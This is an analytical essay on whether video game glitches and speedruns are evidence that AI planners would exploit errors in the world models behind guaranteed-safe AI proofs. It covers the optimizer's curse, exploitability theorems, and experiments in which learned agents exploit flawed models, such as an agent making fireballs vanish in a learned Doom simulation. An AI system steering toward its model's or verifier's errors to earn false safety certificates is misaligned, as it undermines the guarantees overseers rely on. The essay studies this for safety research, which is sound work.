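# How far video game glitches count as evidence about verified world models

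## Game glitches, world models and the comparison between them

A glitch is behaviour that a video game's program produces but its designers did not intend. Players who race to finish games have found hundreds of glitches, and learning programs that play games have found some too. Some people in AI safety see these finds as a warning about proposals to prove that an AI system is safe. Any such proof holds only relative to a mathematical model of the world, which can have flaws just as a game can. If a determined search can find the flaws in a game, it might also find the flaws in the model. The strength of the evidence from games depends on what games and such models have in common.

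### Engines, glitches and speedruns

A game engine is the program that computes a game's next state from its current state and the player's inputs. Almost every game runs the cycle described in the *Game Loop* chapter of the book *Game Programming Patterns*. The program reads the player's input, advances the simulation by one step, draws the result on the screen and starts again. At 60 cycles (or "frames") a second, each cycle must finish in about 16 milliseconds.

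An engine can be written as a function *f* that takes a state *s* and an input *a* and returns the next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*). *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the shooting game *Doom*, where the state is the contents of the program's memory, the inputs are key presses, and *f* is the program's logic. The player sees only the screen, which shows part of the state.

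Even the apparent luck in older games comes from an algorithm that outputs random-looking numbers, according to the glossary of TASVideos, a website about tool-assisted runs. On the consoles that ran them, the same inputs from the same starting state give the same game every time, so a playthrough amounts to a list of inputs. A controller with eight buttons has 256 combinations, so at 60 frames a second, one second of play allows 256⁶⁰ sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. Most of these differ in ways that hardly matter, but testers try only a tiny fraction of the rest.

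The engine computes every next state with *f*, and nothing in *f* marks a transition as a glitch. Calling a transition a glitch means judging what the designers wanted, which can be hard. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards, so runners spend much of the game walking backwards. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) counts this as good use of the intended rules and reports that the speedrunning community has no agreed definition of a glitch.

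Walking through a wall is a clearer case. In *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), if Mario ends up inside a wall, the game moves him backwards until he is out. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how players use this rule. If Mario turns around just before he enters the wall, the rule pushes him through it and out the other side. Players call this the wall moonwalk, and speedrunners use it to skip whole sections of the game.

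A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a set part of it, as fast as possible. Runners keep separate leaderboards for separate rules. "Any%" rules let a runner reach the ending by almost any means, including glitches, while "glitchless" rules forbid glitches. The any% record for *Super Mario World* in Forward and colleagues' list, which dates from 2020, is 41 seconds.

To make a tool-assisted speedrun, a player enters the inputs one by one in an emulator (software that reproduces a console) and then replays them. TASVideos compares the finished file to a piano roll. The player can slow the game down or advance it one frame at a time, read values from its memory, and return to a saved state after any mistake. TASVideos estimates that one run may take from 50 to 200,000 such retries.

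Programs can also search this way. Groß and colleagues describe a 2009 competition to write software that plays a Mario game. The winning entry treated each state of the game as a point, linked it to the states that the possible inputs would produce, and looked for the shortest path to the right-hand edge of the screen. Any process, human or machine, that searches like this for the plan with the best score is an optimizer.

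### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description, written or learned, of what would happen after a given action. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks, by proof or bound, that a plan or system meets the specification relative to the world model.

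One of their examples is an AI system that controls the synthesis of DNA and similar molecules. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the system must show that each sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit.

The formal definition shows how close a world model is to a game engine. A world model takes a state and an action, as *f* does, but it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The probabilities express ordinary chance, while the set covers uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. For example, a model might list several ways a person could behave, and the verifier would then have to check the specification against each. Mathematically, a game engine is the special case in which the set holds a single distribution that puts all its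 weight on one outcome.

The specification then gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates that value. The calculation doesn't include the real world, so the guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add the condition that the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

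They also give a simple rule for carrying a guarantee over to reality. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, that is about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million and about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The rule assumes that this bound on error holds along the path the system actually takes, which the argument from glitches gives reason to doubt.

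World models vary widely in kind, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column adds a comparison with games that is not in their ranking.

| Level | World model | Resemblance to a game engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None: there is no separate program to search |
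| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Close in use: it computes what comes next, though nobody wrote its rules |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they already trust | Partial: many candidate engines, each with some credence |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Close in form: explicit rules that people can read, but with probabilities and an audit |
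| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Slight: it also steps from state to state, but no ordinary engine carries such a proof |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None: there is no program whose errors a plan could use |

A single system can combine models of different levels. For example, its builders might use a stronger model for its sensors and a weaker one for the people around it.

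The two subjects overlap at Level 1, because a trained simulator can itself be a game engine. Valevski and colleagues recorded a learning agent as it played *Doom* and trained a neural network on the recordings. The network predicts the next frame from recent frames and key presses, at 20 frames a second. Human raters shown short clips of the simulation and the real game side by side identified the real one only 58 to 60 percent of the time. But given the same inputs, the simulation and the real game often diverged after a few steps. The training reduced average error over the recorded situations, and a low average there is little evidence of accuracy in situations that the recordings lack.

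*MultiGen* (2026) describes a learned engine with more structure. One module stores the map and the player's position, another predicts the next frame, and a third updates the position. This makes part of the state explicit, as in a hand-written engine.

### The argument from glitches

Set out as steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Optimizers, such as speedrunners and learning agents, find errors in game engines.
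2. An AI system that plans by searching for the best-scoring course of action is an optimizer.
3. A world model, like a game engine, is an imperfect program.
4. So a planner will find the errors in its world model.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion is only as strong as the similarity between the cases. "Error" means something slightly different in each, because an engine is in error when it departs from what its designers intended, and a world model when it departs from the world.

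Published comparisons between game glitches and world models often don't cover verified models. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a short online post, proposes software that would detect and block glitches in any game. Its scoring rule rewards the software for each glitch it blocks and penalises it for blocking play that is merely clever. The post defends the project as practice for making learning agents' rewards and simulated environments more robust, arguing that both tasks have fuzzy boundaries that are hard to define formally. But a training environment comes with no proof, so applying the lesson to guaranteed-safe AI takes a further step.

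Dalrymple and colleagues themselves provide some support for that step. They begin their case for proofs with the weakness of testing, recalling that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Anyone who distrusts tested systems for this reason has to ask why a planner would not similarly exploit flaws in a world model that its builders had only tested.

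People draw six claims from the comparison, some about games and some about the models:

1. Discovery: search finds errors that designers and testers missed.
2. Selection: the best-scoring plans rely on errors more often than ordinary plans do.
3. Combination: small errors can combine into a large effect.
4. Persistence: errors keep turning up for years.
5. Kinds: the same kinds of error will recur in world models.
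6. Weak proofs: a proof relative to a model therefore gives little assurance.

The wall moonwalk is one example of discovery. Learning agents have made others, though press accounts of them should be read with care. CinemaBlend, in *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch*, reported on an agent that played the Atari game *Q\*bert* and learned to jump off a ledge so that an enemy would follow it and die. This may be skilful play rather than an error in the program, and deciding which it is again depends on what the designers intended.

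The leaderboards are the natural evidence for selection. Any% runs often look nothing like ordinary play, and Groß and colleagues note that some communities ban particular glitches because they make a run trivial. The communities would not need these bans if the glitches did not win. We should also expect the effect on general statistical grounds, because a search for the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high by mistake.

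A famous example of combination is in *Super Mario World*. Forward and colleagues describe a 45-second run in which the player jumps and throws shells on the first level until several objects are at exact pixel positions. Those positions leave a chosen address in the console's memory. The player then triggers a separate fault in how the game loads objects, and the console jumps to that address and starts the closing credits, even though the player has not completed any levels.

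As an example of persistence, the same paper describes the Barrier Skip in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*. Players suspected that they could get past a certain barrier, but it took years for someone to do it by accident, and more years for anyone to repeat it. Errors in games lasted partly because some were hard to find, but also because studios of that period seldom patched a game after its release, so the errors that players did find stayed in place.

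The most systematic evidence is on the kinds of glitches that occur. Forward and colleagues collected 237 glitches from a fan-run wiki, all in four Mario games released between 1985 and 1996, and matched them to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. By their count, 179 fit existing categories. The other 58 needed seven new ones, such as badly drawn boundaries around objects. They also looked briefly at *Super Mario Maker 2*, a 2019 game that shares no code with the originals, and found characters passing through surfaces there too.

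The mix of errors varied a good deal even among the four games. Mistakes in handling inputs and numbers made up half the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* and 5 percent of those in *Super Mario 64*. Mistakes in timing and tracking states rose from 28 to 54 percent. The study's categories are informed guesses about causes, based on what happens on the screen and not on the source code.

No glitch bears directly on the claim about weak proofs. That claim is an inference from the other five claims, and it needs the added premise that a verifier can do no better than the model it works from. Dalrymple and colleagues answer complaints of this general sort by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs.

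Games and verified world models differ in four ways that could weaken or strengthen these claims. A game advances in whole frames and stores its numbers with limited precision, while the physical world varies continuously. Whatever a game's engine computes is what happens in the game, whereas a world model describes something outside itself. Game studios test their products but do not ordinarily prove anything about them, so the familiar glitches come from unverified programs. Engines are also built for speed, and TASVideos traces many glitches to shortcuts that programmers took because processors were slow, while the builders of a safety model can choose approximations that err on the side of caution.

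Glitch hunters study a game's code, watch its memory and share what they find over decades, because they want to finish the game faster. People who discuss the comparison disagree about whether an AI planner would have similar knowledge of its world model, or a comparable reason to look for errors in it.

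## Why a search for the best plan selects the model's errors

A planner that scores many plans with its world model and keeps the highest-scoring one can end up relying on the model's errors without looking for them. Some plans score well because they are good and others because the model overrates them, and the planner cannot distinguish the two by comparing scores. Statistics and experiments on learned models both help establish how strong this effect is, without relying on evidence from speedrunning.

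### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one will tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first when its value is overestimated.

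In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation *s*, a measure of the typical error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85*s*. With ten options the average is 1.54*s*, and the same calculation gives about 3.2*s* for a thousand options and 4.9*s* for a million.

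Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate, W, is never underrated on average. W's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, B, and W's true value is no higher than B's. W's overrating, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. Since B is singled out by its true value and not by its estimate, its overrating averages zero, so W's must average zero or more.

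The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54*s* too high on average, and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations, the estimate is 0.21*s* too high and the best option wins 92 percent of the time. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader pointed out a mistake. The simulation in their original paper gave an average overestimate of only 0.05*s* at two standard deviations.

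So the curse is worst when the options are nearly equal in value. A long search tends to create that situation, because once it has discarded the poor plans, the remaining ones differ little in true value, and errors in the model's estimates determine how they rank.

Shared errors weaken the curse. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and that option wins. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50 percent and the winner's average overrating is zero. Plans scored by the same world model will share many errors. For example, a model that overestimates the grip of a robot's wheels will overrate every plan that involves driving. A million plans may therefore contain far fewer than a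 million independent errors. The shared error remains, but searching harder doesn't make it larger.

If errors follow a normal curve, overrating also grows very slowly with the number of plans. Even if a planner could score all of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ input sequences possible in one second of a console game, and the errors were independent, the model would overrate the winner by only about 26*s*. If errors in world models were like this, a builder could allow for them with a generous margin.

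Glitches are a different kind of error, because the engine does what its designers intended most of the time and something wildly different in a few situations. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 contains an error that adds 20*s* to its score. The error adds an average of only 0.0002*s* per plan, which no ordinary test would detect. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 0.01 percent chance of finding a plan with the error. A planner that compares a million should expect to find ten, and one of those ten will almost certainly get the highest score, because the best of the other plans is overrated by only about 5*s*. The strength of the argument from selection therefore depends more on whether the planner's model has rare, large errors than on how many plans it compares.

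### When an overrated plan is also a bad choice

The optimizer's curse shows that the winner's score is too high, but the winner can still be the right plan to pick. In the example with three worthless options, the choice makes no difference. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes overrating the chosen option from regret, the loss from choosing something other than the best, and shows that the right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce. Model exploitation involves regret because it means preferring a plan that would do worse in the true world than an alternative.

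For a safety guarantee, though, overrating a plan can do harm even when it causes no regret. Suppose a verifier passes any plan whose risk the model puts below some limit, but every available plan is too risky. If each plan's true risk is two standard deviations of the model's error above the limit, and the errors are normal and independent, about 2.3 percent of the plans will pass anyway. A planner that keeps submitting plans until one passes will need about 44 attempts on average. The plan that passes is no worse than the others, but its certificate is false.

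The planner would need more attempts if the gap were wider, about 32,000 at four standard deviations. Builders can widen the gap by using a model that errs on the side of predicting danger. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that searching further would not improve the plan's score.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst would have expected beforehand. If true values vary about as much as the errors do, the corrected estimate lies halfway between the raw estimate and the prior average. With the right probabilities, this removes the curse entirely, but Ben-Haim questions where the analyst would get them.

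If every plan's score is equally uncertain, the correction pulls all the scores towards the average in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The planner then picks the same plan as before, but with a more realistic score. The correction can change the choice only if someone knows which scores are more uncertain than others, and this is hard to know when the model has a few hidden errors.

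### Average error and uniform error

The (1 − ε)ⁿ rule that Dalrymple and colleagues give for extending a guarantee to reality has the same problem. For a plan of *n* = 100 steps and an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step, the rule gives at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, chance of meeting the specification.

The arithmetic is sound. If the chance of avoiding an error at each step is at least 0.999, given no earlier errors, the chances multiply. If errors at different steps are linked in some unknown way, subtracting *n*ε from one gives a more cautious bound of 0.900, which is hardly different. But whether the result applies to a plan depends on which steps the figure of 0.001 describes.

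Consider two models that look equally accurate in testing.

- Model A has an error rate of 0.001 everywhere. Whatever the situation and the action, there is one chance in a thousand that the world does something the model excludes.
- Model B is exactly right in almost every situation and always wrong in a few. The steps that ordinary plans take land in one of the bad situations one time in a thousand.

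A tester who tries ordinary 100-step plans will find that about 90 percent run without an error with either model, assuming that Model B's bad situations are scattered more or less at random along the plans. Using a planner to search for the best plan does not change this for Model A, because every plan is equally exposed to error and has a 0.905 chance of meeting none. With Model B, the planner can choose a route through a bad situation, and the search will favour that route if the model's mistake there makes it look short or safe. The chance that the chosen plan runs without an error can then fall to zero.

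Model A has a uniform error bound, which holds for every state and action, whereas Model B's 0.001 is an average over typical plans. That average is reliable for a plan fixed before consulting the model, but not for a plan chosen using the model. The danger in using Dalrymple and colleagues' rule is therefore setting ε to a number from ordinary testing.

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about learned models in general. It argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, and that when a planner uses a model, the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. In one example, a robot's model no longer represents an obstacle that is hidden from view, so it predicts a clear path and the planner selects that path. The error may affect a tiny share of all possible paths, but it makes those paths look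 attractive.

To get a figure for ε that still holds for the plans the search selects, a builder can either prove a limit on the error for every state and action or measure how often the plans the planner returns go wrong. Measuring requires carrying out those plans, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so if one of the possible failures is a catastrophe. The builder also has to repeat the measurement whenever the planner becomes stronger, since a longer search may return different plans.

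### What can be proved about misranked plans

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) replaces the statistical argument with theorems. It considers a world with a finite number of states and actions, where each step gives a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards matter, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

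Write *J*(π) for the value of a policy π in the true world and *J*′(π) for its value according to the model. The paper's definition is that the model is exploitable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

*J*(π₁) > *J*(π₂) and *J*′(π₂) > *J*′(π₁).

In other words, the model puts at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

Its first corollary is that this almost always happens when the model ranks policies differently from the true ranking. The corollary requires that some policies be better than others, both in the world and in the model. It also requires that the available policies include at least one policy together with every slight variation of it, where a variation changes the probability of taking each action by a small amount.

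In geometric terms, the proof treats policies as points on a map and their values as heights, with one landscape for the true world and another for the model. If a direction at some point leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, a tiny step forwards and a tiny step back give two policies that the model misranks. Otherwise, the two landscapes rise and fall together everywhere, and the paper shows that they rank all policies identically.

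The result still holds if the planner is restricted to sensible policies. A second corollary extends it to the set of all policies within a given distance of the best and to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

The title is somewhat stronger than the theorem. A model can be wrong about the world and still rank policies correctly. The paper includes a three-state example in which the model replaces 30 percent of each true probability with pure chance, yet still correctly ranks the policies considered, which range from never taking a certain action to always taking it. The corollary's contribution is also fairly narrow, because it assumes that the model's ranking differs from the true one. Two rankings can differ because one has a tie where the other has a winner. The corollary shows that ties can't be the only disagreement, and that the model must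 reverse a strict preference somewhere.

A planner will not necessarily pick the worse policy in a misranked pair, because both policies might be far from the top of the model's ranking. Even if it does, the loss may be negligible, because the two policies in the proof can be almost identical. The results also do not cover continuous worlds or worlds that the agent can only partly observe, which the paper lists among its limitations.

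The theorem also does not cover a planner that chooses from a short list of plans. The paper reports that it found no general condition under which a flawed model is safe on such a list, but its own counterexample is rather reassuring. The example has two states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The list contains a policy that always takes the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that does so in only one of the states. The first policy ranks highest and the second lowest, whatever the model predicts about movement between the states. No model can get this ranking wrong, so the example cannot supply a flawed but safe model that ranks the policies differently.

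The paper's more useful result for guaranteed-safe AI concerns large mistakes. It ignores a reversal unless the gap between the two policies exceeds some tolerance *t*, both in the world and in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones for any state and action, using a standard measure that runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no outcome in common. No reversal larger than *t* is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

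*H* = ½ × [(1 + *t*) + √((1 − *t*)² + 4*t*/ε)].

For a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√ε. An error ε of 0.001 gives a safe horizon of about 33 steps, and an error of one in a million gives about 1,000. So a model that is a thousand times more accurate allows plans about thirty times as long.

The bound is tight, so no longer horizon would be safe in every case. The example that shows this can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs. One button is harmless, and each press of the other has a one in a thousand chance of stopping the machine for good. The model swaps the two buttons. Over an effective horizon of 33 steps, pressing the harmless button earns about 33 and pressing the other earns about 32. This loss of roughly 3 percent is close to the failure chance implied by (1 − ε)ⁿ for the same error and number of steps,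 so the two rules agree well for a model of this kind.

Both rules need a uniform bound. In the formula for *H*, ε is the maximum error over all states and actions, so one badly predicted state can make it large. Suppose a model of *Super Mario Bros.* is perfect except that Mario always stops at walls. In the wall moonwalk, the model's prediction would then have no overlap with the actual outcome, so ε would be 1. For a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon would fall to two steps. A planner might still do well with such a model, but the theorem would no longer give a useful guarantee.

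### Experiments with learned models

For some years, researchers have watched planners exploit learned models. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a scene from *Doom*, which the network had learned from recordings of random play. The agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

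In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the learned model from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither worked in the real game. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, which a simple evolutionary search had tuned for a high score. The part of the model that predicted what came next had about 1.7 million.

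Ha and Schmidhuber tried to make such tricks less reliable by adding randomness to the model's predictions. A setting called temperature controls the amount.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, which was better than the agent trained at the lowest temperature. This is the most striking contrast in the table, but it is weak evidence that the search selected the model's errors. With so little randomness, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly any policy would have scored close to 2,100 in the model, so the search did not have to find a special one. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, because the agent had to move in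 a particular way to produce that error. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the model, though its results varied widely between runs.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured selection much more directly in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using three published world models that other researchers had built for planning. These models take camera images and predict the future in a compressed form. In a task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal.

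The planner in Tian and colleagues' main experiment uses the cross-entropy method, a standard search. It draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions and has the model predict where each one leads. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted endings are closest to the goal and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round, each time from the same starting point, to see whether further searching improved it.

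On the Wall task, searching longer helped only at first. The plan solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the model predicted better and better results. By the 30th round, the plan was failing on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On all 61 of these problems where the researchers could compare the failing plan with a successful one, the model rated the failing plan higher.

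They also measured how much of the predicted difference between two plans' scores remained when they carried out the plans. On the Wall task, the figure was 85 percent at round 10 and 44 percent at round 20. The optimizer's curse would produce such a drop, since by round 20 the remaining plans were similar and the model's errors had more influence on their ranking.

The effect was far from universal, even with unverified neural networks as the models. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method, the search ended up failing on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems it had solved earlier. In the other six, that figure was at most 8 percent, and in two of those it was zero. Comparing more plans in each round did not clearly increase failures. On Wall, the success rate was 39 percent with 300 plans per round and 45 percent with 900, a difference that was not statistically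 significant.

For Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units for each unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent's position. Its error on the usual held-out test data was normal, so it didn't reveal the problem. The planner's failing plans contained actions that were too large, but the mistake made them look correct. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 percent, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 5 percent.

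Someone who could recognise the bad plans would not need to find the underlying mistake. Tian and colleagues tried to detect bad plans with several scores, including the model's own predicted cost and the distance between the predicted ending and the nearest training image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none did better than 0.63. The predicted ending of a failing plan usually looked like an ordinary training image, because the search had chosen the plan for its good predicted ending.

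Keeping every action within the range of the training data cut the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. It made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, because most of the failing plans there used ordinary actions in an unusual sequence. The combination of small errors in *Super Mario World* is similar, since each jump and throw is also a normal move.

Their repair checks the plan against its own prediction. A small second network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the actions that would lead from one to the other. If this estimate differs from the total in the plan, the planner lowers the plan's score. The check raised success on Wall after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 percent without any correction to the world model, and it added only 0.2 percent to planning time. It can help even if it sometimes misjudges a plan, as long as it lowers the scores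 of bad plans more, on average, than those of good ones. But it brought no significant gain to the six combinations that already worked well, and in some of them success was lower with the check.

The repair shows that a planner's tendency to select the model's errors can be reduced with little effort, but it does not supply a uniform bound. On Wall, the planner still failed by the end of the search on ten percent of the problems it had solved earlier, and a stronger optimizer might find plans that pass the check but still fail.

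The published procedure for Wall would have hidden most of the damage on that task. It stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins, and lets the agent make a second plan from wherever the first one left it. Under those conditions, the planner solved 88 percent of the problems without the check and 89 percent with it. Replanning helps when a failed plan leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall, but it offers much less protection when the first failure is irreversible, such as an AI system releasing a dangerous molecule.

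The "real" outcomes in these experiments also came from computer programs. Ha and Schmidhuber tested their agent in the actual *Doom* scene, and Tian and colleagues ran their plans in simulators. This let the researchers measure each model's errors exactly and carry out thousands of bad plans without real-world consequences. But a simulator has fixed rules, and the learned model was trained on data generated by those same rules. The physical world can also depart from a model in ways no one has thought to simulate.

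## What speedrunners know and want, compared with an AI planner

The most famous glitches come from people who know a game's program far better than ordinary players do and have had decades to study it. An AI planner might know its world model better or worse than these people know the game. It would also search much faster and might have a different goal. The claims about discovery and persistence depend on how much these differences matter.

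### How glitch hunters work

*Super Mario 64* (1996) is one of the best-documented cases. Mario collects stars to open doors in a castle and fights the villain Bowser three times. Players have decompiled the game, turning its machine code back into readable source code. TASVideos hosts a guide to its mechanics, tricks and glitches, and players run Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game. By the game's 30th anniversary in June 2026, speedrun.com had more than 52,000 recorded attempts, according to Pocket Tactics' *Exploring Super Mario 64's legacy on its 30th birthday*.

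Reading the code can reveal errors that nobody would encounter by playing. Creative Bloq's *Super Mario 64 is still revealing design secrets after almost 29 years* describes a fan who studied the code and found several ways to break the game by staying in one scene for a very long time, 14 months in one case.

A tool-assisted run from 2016 shows how closely players study the engine. At one point, Mario has to punch his way past the corner of a wall, and he loses his speed if the punch hits. The players explain in their notes on TASVideos that the game checks a single point 50 units in front of Mario and counts a hit if that point is within 5 units of a wall. They combined this rule with the game's stored coordinates for two nearby walls to calculate which speeds would work at each angle. The best angle needed a speed between about 394 and 400, so they changed how Mario climbs the stairs beforehand,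 which made the run one frame shorter.

Exact replay makes such work easy to share. Japanese players gave their input files to the mostly Western team, which copied parts of them directly into the new run.

The team built the run in an emulator but wanted it to work on a real console. An emulator is a model of a console, and the team's search led to one of the model's errors. When Mario moved at extreme speed, some routes that worked in the emulator crashed the console. For most of the project nobody knew why, so the team tested routes on real machines to find safe ones. Peter Fedak eventually recorded data from the crashes and traced them to the conversion of very large numbers. The console stops when it cannot convert a number, while emulators continue with a wrong value.

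A planner with a flawed world model faces much the same problem. The team solved it because they could crash a console as often as they liked and cared whether the run worked on one. They refused on principle to exploit the emulator's mistakes. A planner that scores plans only by its world model would not reject a plan for exploiting that model's mistakes.

### Thirty years of discoveries

*Super Mario 64* came out in Japan on 23 June 1996, according to Glitch City Laboratories' *Super Mario 64*. The designers required 70 stars for the last level, but players have gradually reduced that number to zero. Their main tool is the backwards long jump, in which Mario jumps backwards repeatedly on stairs or a slope until he is fast enough to get past locked doors. *History of The Backwards Long Jump* traces its first appearances. The news articles *It took almost 28 years*, by Lewis, and *New speedrun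 discovery "will change Super Mario 64 forever"*, from GamesRadar+, cover more recent finds.

| Years after release | Find | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A magazine explains how to reach the last level with 50 stars by jumping backwards (November 2000) | *History of The Backwards Long Jump* |
| Nearly 7 | A player posts the trick online, and others use it to pass a second door (March 2003) | *History of The Backwards Long Jump* |
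| 11 | First tool-assisted run with no stars (December 2007) | TASVideos |
| About 19 | "Parallel universes": at extreme speed, Mario can travel across invisible copies of the map (2015) | TASVideos |
| 20 | Mario opens an underwater door in the castle moat, which makes one of the Bowser fights unnecessary (September 2016) | TASVideos |
| Almost 28 | Players open another door that they had thought impossible to open | Lewis |
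| Nearly 30 | The "crackslide", an easy way past a door that used to require one of the game's hardest tricks | GamesRadar+ |

Some of the tricks that players found late are very hard, and others are very easy. After the first run with no stars, one player wrote that nothing could improve the game further "apart from opening the door in the moat, which is impossible". Players finally opened it by sending Mario on a detour through another level at enormous speed. The crackslide takes only a couple of backflips and a slide along a railing. Its discoverers first showed it with emulator tools, and another player repeated it by hand within minutes.

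The table shows when each find became public, but someone may have made it earlier. According to VGFacts, the Shindou edition, a 1997 Japanese re-release, removed the backwards long jump by limiting Mario's backward speed. That was three years before the magazine article, so Nintendo's programmers may have known about the error before most players did.

*Super Mario 64* is also unusual because few other games attract so much study for so long. In a less popular game, an error might survive for decades because nobody looks for it. The table shows that even if many skilled people search for several years without finding a new error, that is weak evidence that none remain.

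Years of play are a poor measure for comparing people with machines, because machines can play much faster. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) describe learning agents that test games at the publisher Electronic Arts. They estimate that their agents, running on four computers, played as much as about 3,000 people would in the same time. At that rate, the agents would get through 30 years of one person's continuous play in less than four days. If finding a glitch only takes more attempts, a planner could find it very quickly.

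Finding some glitches takes knowledge as well as repeated attempts. In 2026, 40 years after the release of *Super Mario Bros.*, players achieved arbitrary code execution in it, meaning they could make the console run instructions they chose. According to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), the work began when someone noticed a crash in the sequel, *The Lost Levels*. Experienced players treated the crash as a sign of a deeper fault, and a runner called Kosmic assembled a team to look for the same fault in the original game. Infobae's *Después de 40 años encuentran un nuevo secreto en Super Mario Bros* (2026) mentions countless hours of testing and many failed attempts.

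HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* describes a trick that works only on the Japanese disk version. The player first has to finish the game, because doing so replaces one type of enemy with another. The player then enters a glitched level, overloads the game with objects until it crashes, resets the console and does the same again.

Nothing would direct a search for only the fastest time toward a crash. Such a search would also reject the finished trick, because the shortest route takes 5 minutes and 15 seconds, slower than an ordinary record run. Kosmic said the point was mainly the achievement. Some of the best evidence for persistence therefore comes from people who enjoy looking for errors, a motive that a planner built only to maximize its score lacks.

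### Programs that knew only the game

Some people recommend speedruns for picturing what a powerful AI system might do in pursuit of a goal. They argue that a program can work perfectly in normal use and still fail when someone deliberately pushes it into strange states. Sceptics say that speedruns depend on knowledge from outside the game, such as its source code, and that an AI system acting in the physical world can't look up the source code of physics. Defenders of the comparison reply that learning programs have found glitches without such knowledge.

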